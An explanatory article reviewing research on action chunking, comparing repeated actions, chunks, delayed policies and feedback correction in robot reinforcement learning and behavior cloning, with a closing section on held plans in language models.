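*Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (Hahn and Choi, September 2026) compared repeated actions with chunks on 25 simulated robot tasks, including walking and handling objects with two hands. All the agents in the table below used versions of PPO, a policy gradient method, and learned without recordings. One agent repeated each action for four steps, and another committed to chunks of four actions.

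The researchers called a task sensitive if repetition changed PPO's score by more than 30% and neutral otherwise. They left out four tasks on which PPO scored close to zero. In the table, ordinary PPO scores 1.

| Agent | 10 neutral tasks | 11 sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Chunks | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chunks with correction | 1.24 | 1.33 |

The first row partly reflects how the researchers sorted the tasks, because they sorted them by the same scores. Still, it shows that repetition was nearly harmless on almost half of the 21 tasks. Hahn and Choi take the drop on the other tasks as evidence that those tasks need frequent feedback.

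But the second row suggests that much of the harm from repetition on the sensitive tasks may have come from being unable to vary the action. An agent that commits to a chunk of four actions goes just as long without reacting to new observations as one that repeats an action four times, yet it lost only 8% on these tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the chunk agent also estimates advantages differently, and choosing tasks by their repetition scores can exaggerate the loss from repetition.

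The best agent added a second network that receives the current state at every step and adjusts the planned action. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, at no more than about 2% of the size of the planned actions on a simulated humanoid. When the researchers gave this network only the state at the start of each chunk, the retrained agent kept 88% of its performance, so fresh observations account for part of the gain. Without chunks, the two networks did only slightly better than PPO. The researchers tuned the penalty for each task, while PPO used published settings.

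Correction mattered more as chunks got longer. On five tasks that allowed longer chunks, the corrected agent's average score relative to PPO fell from 1.39 with chunks of four to 1.21 with chunks of 16. Without correction, the average fell from 1.14 to 0.68.

### Why chunks help robots that imitate

Many robots learn by behavior cloning, which trains a policy to predict an expert's actions in recorded demonstrations. It uses no rewards or action values, so chunks of actions can't help by widening an action gap or spreading reward information. Even so, policies that execute several actions per observation often do better than those that take a new observation at every step.

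Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to memory. Most such policies receive only the last one or two images, while human experts remember what they have just done. Suppose an expert always pauses for ten steps to check a grip. Nothing visible changes during the pause, so a policy without memory learns to move on with a probability of about one in ten at each step. It then has a 12% chance of still waiting after 20 steps. A policy that executes a long chunk can reproduce the pause because it doesn't choose a new action at every step.

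To test this, the researchers trained policies to predict 15 actions from two images, and varied the number executed from 1 to 15. They used four simulated tasks, including screwing a leg into a table and inserting a gear. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often when they executed an intermediate number of actions. With demonstrations from programmed experts that used no more memory than the policy, executing one action at a time was best, and success generally fell as the number rose. On the table task, adding pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the programmed expert made an intermediate number best again.

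Policies with more memory did best when they committed to fewer actions. On the table task with 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions fell from six with two images in memory to one or two with 16 or 20 images. The same pattern appeared on two real robot tasks, with 20 trials per setting.

| Images seen | Actions executed | Dispensing one pill | Slipping paper into a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
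| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

The reversal is clearer than the improvement in the best result. The best policy with eight images succeeded 18 times against 15 with the pills, and 17 times against 16 with the paper. More memory didn't always help. Policies did worse on both tasks with 12 images at the shortest execution length, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data a policy needs to learn from a longer history.

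### Memory or compounding errors?

An older explanation is that chunks stop errors from compounding. A cloned policy makes a small mistake, which takes the robot to a state that the expert never visited, where it makes a larger one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that sufficiently long chunks keep the robot's behavior stable if its motion is stable without feedback, meaning that small disturbances die out by themselves. An imperfect policy that keeps reacting to these disturbances can amplify them, but one that is following a chunk lets them die out. An arm that settles into whatever position it is told to take is stable in this sense, but a pole balanced on a cart is not.

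Zhang and colleagues also found that committing to long action sequences helped when the expert used no memory and the policy could see everything relevant. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this experiment may have used too little data. They also note that its expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that keeping only the successful attempts can make the expert look as if it used hidden information.

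Their tests support both explanations to some extent. With only 100 demonstrations from an expert without memory, executing four actions in a row worked best. With 200 or more, executing longer sequences was no longer better. Three rounds of corrections for the policy's own failures, another standard remedy for compounding errors, changed the best number of actions little or not at all. These tests covered only the table task.

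In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) question whether the robot has to commit to a sequence of actions at all. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step from an image taken several steps earlier. These policies act on old information, as chunked policies do, but they don't commit to a sequence.

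| Tasks | Latest image | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, 90 varied tasks | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Square, fitting a nut on a peg | 69% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Tool Hang, assembling a frame and hanging a tool | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunks. A person's current action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier, which fits the idea that people act partly from memory. But memory couldn't fully explain why chunks helped. They also helped on some tasks where old images predicted the action no better than new ones, and across tasks, the benefit of chunks had little correlation with the predictive advantage of old images.

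Lazzati and colleagues think old images also help because the robot had drifted less from the expert's path when they were taken. They prove that in the worst case, the loss of a policy that uses the latest state grows in proportion to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in the task. If predictions stay accurate throughout a chunk of k actions, the upper bound on the loss grows only as (k+1)^(H/k), and the same bound applies to a policy with a delay of k steps. For H = 100 and k = 10, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Each multiplies a small prediction error, but both are too large to give a useful estimate of the loss in a real task.

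A fixed delay was not enough on Tool Hang. For this task, the researchers propose that a chunk policy works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. In training, the policy learns to predict the same action from the current image, the previous one and earlier ones. Picking a delay at random at each step, which uses all these predictions, recovered most of the difference.

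The two 2026 studies conflict less than they seem to. Libero has only 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues also found that long execution helped with an expert without memory when data were scarce. Lazzati and colleagues write that policies shown the full history usually do very badly, which they also attribute to too little data. Chunks may therefore mainly guard against compounding errors when there are few demonstrations, and mainly make up for missing memory when there are more. The high score of delayed policies also suggests that Libero tasks rarely require quick reactions, whereas a robot dispensing pills has to stop as soon as the first one falls.

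### Held plans in language models

For a language model, each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train models on computer code together with a hidden plan that tends to stay the same for several tokens. Training penalizes departures from a rule that keeps the previous plan with probability α and otherwise draws one at random. With α = 0.9, a plan lasts about ten tokens. The model still picks each token after reading all the earlier ones, so the plan is closer to an option than to a chunk. The researchers prove that longer plans shorten the effective horizon and so lower a limit on the number of rounds that a basic learning method needs. On two coding tests, the method scored on average 4 points higher than ordinary next-token prediction, and later reinforcement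 learning also progressed faster. But the method also adds written reasoning to the training data, which could account for some or all of the gain.
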